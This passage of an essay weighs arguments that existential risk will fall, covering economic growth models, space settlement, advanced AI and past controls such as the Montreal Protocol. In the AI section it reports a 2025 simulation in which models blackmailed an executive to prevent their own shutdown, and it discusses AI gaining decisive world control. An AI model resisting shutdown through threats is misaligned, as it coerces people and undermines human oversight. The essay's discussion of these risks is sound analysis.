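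If existential risk fell at the same pace, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 120 per century, humanity would have a 65 percent chance of surviving the six centuries of decline. If the risk then stayed at 1 in 120, the chance of survival would halve every 8,300 years. The Precipice would be over, but the risk would still be more than eighty times Ord's estimate of the natural risk.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that neither Sagan nor Ord explains what it would mean for humanity to become wise, why anyone should expect it, or how it would reduce risk so much. He considers how much two of Ord's virtues could reduce risk. If humanity were united, leaders would care about everyone's survival, not only that of their own citizens. But many countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, he writes, so unifying them would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times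 as important to whoever was in charge.

His population figures are a little off. Only India and China have more than 5 percent of the world's people. The United States has about 4 percent and Russia less than 2, so the multiple would be about 24 for the United States and 56 for Russia, both still far short of 1,700.

The argument has a bigger weakness: unity would bring more than a stronger incentive. A single world government would have no rival to fight in a nuclear war or to race in building weapons. But Ord guesses that guaranteed peace between the great powers would remove only about a tenth of this century's existential risk, so this doesn't make the argument from wisdom work either.

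Patience would mean giving more weight to people who are not yet born. Thorstad mentions citizens' assemblies and official commissioners for future generations, but doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. The history of such commissioners supports him. Israel created a parliamentary commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse about five years later. Hungary appointed a commissioner in 2008 and merged the office into its general ombudsman's office in 2012.

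Thorstad accepts that several virtues together might be enough, but nobody has worked out how. Growing wisdom could plausibly reduce the risk severalfold over a few centuries, but there is little reason to expect more from it alone.

### Growing richer

A more precise argument comes from economics. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once the country is rich enough to care about clean air, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, proposed that existential risk might follow the same path. His model has two sectors, one producing goods for consumption and the other producing safety, such as pollution controls, secure laboratories or arms treaties. The risk at any moment is

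*δ* = *k* × *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*)

Here *δ* is the chance of catastrophe per year, *k* is a constant, *C* is total consumption and *H* is total safety output. The exponents *ε* and *β* measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety lowers it. If *C* and *H* both double, the risk is multiplied by 2^(*ε* − *β*). It would halve if *ε* = 1 and *β* = 2, and double if *ε* = 2 and *β* = 1.

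If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, the long-run risk depends on which exponent is larger. When *β* is larger, the risk falls exponentially towards zero and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. When they are equal, the risk settles at a constant level, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. When *ε* is larger, the risk grows without limit.

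Aschenbrenner's main idea is that the share would not stay the same. As people get richer, each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them, but they don't value staying alive any less, so they will pay more for safety. Economists use a number called *γ* to describe how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. At *γ* = 1.5, a person whose consumption doubles gets about a third as much from the next dollar as before.

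If *γ* is high enough, people move ever more resources into safety even if they are selfish and impatient. When *ε* is moderately larger than *β*, the risk can then rise for a time before it falls. When *ε* is much larger and the returns to research diminish quickly, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to prevent.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he objects that most people who think existential risk is high blame technology rather than consumption. Consumption drives climate change, but the danger from engineered pathogens grows with the ability to make them, however much people consume. Replacing consumption with technology in the equation might not give the same results, because the safety sector relies on technology too.

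He also doubts that more work or research can always make people safer. Full protection against asteroids would require the ability to deflect large ones, and anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. For that reason, Ord himself thinks developing this technology could be a mistake.

Aschenbrenner also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, given what people want. Thorstad replies that safety benefits the whole world, so each country would like the others to pay for it, and that politicians facing an election have little reason to think about the distant future.

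#### The revised model

Aschenbrenner later rewrote the paper with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make technology the source of the danger and say in a footnote that they believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. The equation becomes

*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and *x* is the fraction of that maximum they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The exponent *α* is above zero, so better technology always raises the risk if policy stays the same.

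Humanity can survive in the long run only if two conditions hold. First, *β* must be larger than *α*, so that people can reduce the risk by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. Otherwise, the only way to prevent an eventual catastrophe is to let consumption fall to zero. Second, *γ* must be above 1. If *γ* is exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, which is too slow because the risks still add up without limit. If *γ* is below 1, the risk levels off above zero.

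Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with *α* = 1, *β* = 2, *γ* = 1.5 and technology growing by 2 percent a year. They set the present risk at about 0.1 percent a year to match the Stern Review's modelling assumption. In the simulation, the risk keeps rising for about 25 years, to roughly 0.18 percent a year, and then starts to fall. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent.

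With these numbers, the risk eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it halves about every 170 years and would take about 1,800 years to reach 1 in 10,000 per century. The total risk over the next hundred years is about 1 in 7, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Humanity still has a good chance of surviving indefinitely, because a steady decline is enough for that, even without the sudden drop to near zero that Thorstad finds implausible.

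So the revision answers his objection about consumption, but not his doubt that people can buy safety, because it assumes that *β* > *α*. That assumption is plausible for nuclear weapons, which governments could dismantle. It is less plausible if one person with cheap equipment could make a deadly pathogen, because giving up more consumption might do little to stop them.

The result also still assumes that policy is optimal, and it is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose each country restrains itself as if survival were worth only a twentieth of its true value, because the rest of the benefit goes to foreigners. The right-hand column shows a rough calculation of this case with the same numbers.

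| | Countries count the full benefit | Countries count a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| People start giving up consumption for safety | in about 25 years | in about 130 years |
| Highest risk | 0.18 percent a year | 1.5 percent a year |
| Chance of long-run survival | 65 percent | about 3 percent |

The risk eventually falls in both columns, and in the long run at the same rate, but in the second it falls too late to help much. This also qualifies Thorstad's point about unity. A twentyfold increase in the incentive could not make humanity safe by itself, but in a world that is getting richer it could make the difference between probable survival and probable destruction.

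Actual policy looks closer to the second column. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gives several reasons in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Companies profit from powerful technology but capture little of the benefit of making it safe. People not yet born can't vote or pay for protection, and a government that prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to. Leigh cites work by the economist Charles Jones, in which spending 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI can be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations.

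One percent of world output is more than $1 trillion. In The Precipice, Ord estimated that about $100 million a year is spent specifically on existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what people give up for safety, because it omits the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Even if the true figure is a hundred times higher, one percent of world output is still about a hundred times larger than that.

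Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if technology creates state risks, a society that grows faster spends less time at each dangerous stage and becomes willing to pay for safety sooner, so the risk might fall earlier. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The summary of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), states that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

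They acknowledge limits to this. If the danger comes from transition risks, faster growth may raise or lower the total risk. In one of their examples, safety policy improves at a fixed pace whatever happens to technology, so speeding up technology turns a future that humanity might survive into certain catastrophe.

The forum post *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* rates some common objections to Aschenbrenner's original model as weak and others as strong, and concludes that the paper should not change anyone's views much. That seems too harsh for the revised version. It doesn't establish that the risk will fall, but it identifies a cause that would operate even if people were selfish and that is at least familiar from the history of pollution. Thorstad notes, however, that economists widely accept that growing wealth will not prevent serious environmental harm in time, although it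 might prevent the most extreme warming.

### Settling other planets

Sagan concluded from the time of perils that every civilisation that survives must learn to travel through space. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in 2019 that settling space is the only realistic way for humanity to last, and Elon Musk gives survival as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars.

If two self-sufficient planets each had an independent 1 in 6 chance of losing all their people in a century, the chance of both losing them in the same century would be 1 in 36. With four planets, the chance of all four losing them would be about 1 in 1,300. Survivors could also resettle any empty planets.

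A settlement on Mars would mainly protect against disasters that are unlikely to strike both planets in the same century, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but natural hazards make up a tiny part of Ord's total. Suppose a settlement removed all the existential risk from natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and ordinary pandemics. If the dangers in Ord's table are independent of one another, the total would drop only from 17.8 to 17.6 percent. Removing the risk from engineered pandemics as well would bring it to about 15 percent. Most of the rest comes from AI, and Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take control of the whole Earth would have trouble with a few settlers on Mars.

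He is equally doubtful that a settlement on Mars would protect against pandemics, but he dismisses the idea too quickly. The journey takes more than six months with present rockets, long enough to reveal most diseases before the ship arrives. A settlement that controlled its own landings would be much harder to infect than a remote island, though an attacker determined to kill everyone could still send the pathogen on purpose.

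The settlement would also have to survive without supplies from Earth, including medicines and microchips, and nobody knows how to build one that could. Ćirković's best argument is about a civilisation spread over many stars, where a distant settlement might have years of warning if nothing can travel faster than light. But a ship moving at a hundredth of the speed of light would take more than four centuries to reach the nearest star, and at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting that long.

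Some writers expect settling space to raise existential risk, for example by leading to military conflict. Space settlement is probably most useful later, for lowering natural risk. It would help keep humanity safe after the Precipice but do little to end it.

### Advanced AI

Thorstad's paper leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the peril, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says in a note that the answer depends on questions about AI that are too difficult to settle in a paper. That is reasonable, but of the proposed ways to end the peril, this one would reduce risk fastest and furthest if it worked.

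Bostrom described in Superintelligence how a machine far more capable than people, or the group that controlled it, might gain so large an advantage that no rival could challenge it. It could then prevent wars, monitor every laboratory and stop dangerous inventions before anyone used them. The risk might fall within years instead of centuries, without people having to become wiser first.

It might also last. Human governments fall because leaders die, successors disagree or rivals defeat them. In a 2022 essay on AI and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could let an institution preserve its goals for millions of years, because people can store digital information in many copies and correct any errors.

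But permanence would preserve a bad government equally well. If the controlling power were cruel, nobody could remove it, and the result would be Ord's "world in chains". Leigh raises the same danger in the Australian Treasury lecture, warning that a government or company with such an advantage could escape competition, elections and international negotiation.

AI could also reduce risk without giving anyone control of the world. It might speed up vaccine design, spot unfamiliar diseases in sewage or help inspectors check that countries keep to a treaty. If such defences cut every risk in Ord's table except AI by 90 percent, and the AI risk did not recur, their total would fall from about 9 percent per century to 0.9 percent. Humanity's chance of survival would then halve every 7,700 years.

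But the same tools help attackers. Leigh explains that language models make specialist knowledge easier to obtain, and AI systems for designing biological molecules make the engineering easier. He expects dangerous uses to advance faster than defences if nobody intervenes, because the profits come from building more capable systems. A government could change that by paying for defences, so his argument is a reason to worry about the default outcome but doesn't rule out a better one.

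People would also have to trust the systems that protected them. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a simulation in which a model working as a company's email agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down. The model threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and most other leading models did the same most of the time. The scenario was artificial, but it is a reason not to assume that a capable system will accept human control.

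In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examined scenarios for advanced AI that range from great abundance to extinction. Leigh reports that in some versions of their model, people would be better off never developing the technology. In the summary of the paper's 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner judge current AI safety work insufficient for the size of the risk.

The newsletter article *AI acceleration* in Faster, Please! summarises Jones's finding that people who dislike risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain alone. They might accept more danger if AI also helped them live longer.

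If the risk from AI is 1 in 10, as Ord estimates, and one in five of the futures in which humanity survives would bring lasting protection, then AI has an 18 percent chance of ending the peril. Both numbers are guesses, but the one in five would have to be about one in a million to bring that chance down to the figure Thorstad gave the time of perils hypothesis, which was less than one in a million in the absence of an argument for it. To keep that figure, he would have to refute the argument from AI almost completely.

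Thorstad has begun to answer it elsewhere. According to *More everything forever*, a forum summary of a book critical of these ideas, he thinks it implausible that humanity could keep existential risk near zero for billions of years. This counts against the most ambitious forecasts, but much less against the hope that AI will make the next ten thousand years safe.

### What people have already brought under control

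The most successful case is the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. Every country has since joined, and they have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty covers. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which two-thirds of the ozone disappeared by 2065.

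Governments had several advantages in restricting CFCs. A handful of companies made most of them and could sell substitutes. The gases had no great military value, and the ozone hole was visible on satellite maps. Few of these advantages apply to AI or to biotechnology, which thousands of laboratories use for good reasons and whose dangers may be invisible until it is too late.

Even this treaty had a lapse in compliance. In 2018 independent scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. These findings led the authorities there to tighten enforcement, and emissions soon dropped again.

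Biological weapons show what can happen without such checks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans them but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2001, talks on a system for checking compliance collapsed after the United States rejected the draft. Ord points out in The Precipice that the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

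The Biological Weapons Convention has probably still helped. No government now admits to having biological weapons, whereas several openly ran programmes in the 1960s. But a shared sense that a weapon is shameful doesn't stop a government that thinks nobody will find out.

Smallpox is the closest people have come to removing a danger completely. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet bioweapons programme, later said that the programme kept developing the virus as a weapon. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health. Leigh notes that researchers have also built horsepox, a close relative, from DNA fragments they ordered for about $100,000. Because countries stopped routine vaccination after eradication, most people alive today would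 have no protection if the virus returned.

Nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986, but the last treaty limiting the two largest expired this year. A country can also give up its weapons entirely, as South Africa did with its six bombs around 1990, but it still knows how to make them, so a government can bring the danger back whenever it wants.

The record is also very short. The Montreal Protocol has been in force for 37 years. By the same test that rules out high rates of natural extinction, its survival excludes only a yearly chance of collapse above about 6 percent, so we can't conclude from it that a treaty will last five hundred years. People have reduced dangers often enough to make a fall in existential risk believable, but none of these controls is old enough to be evidence that the fall would be permanent.
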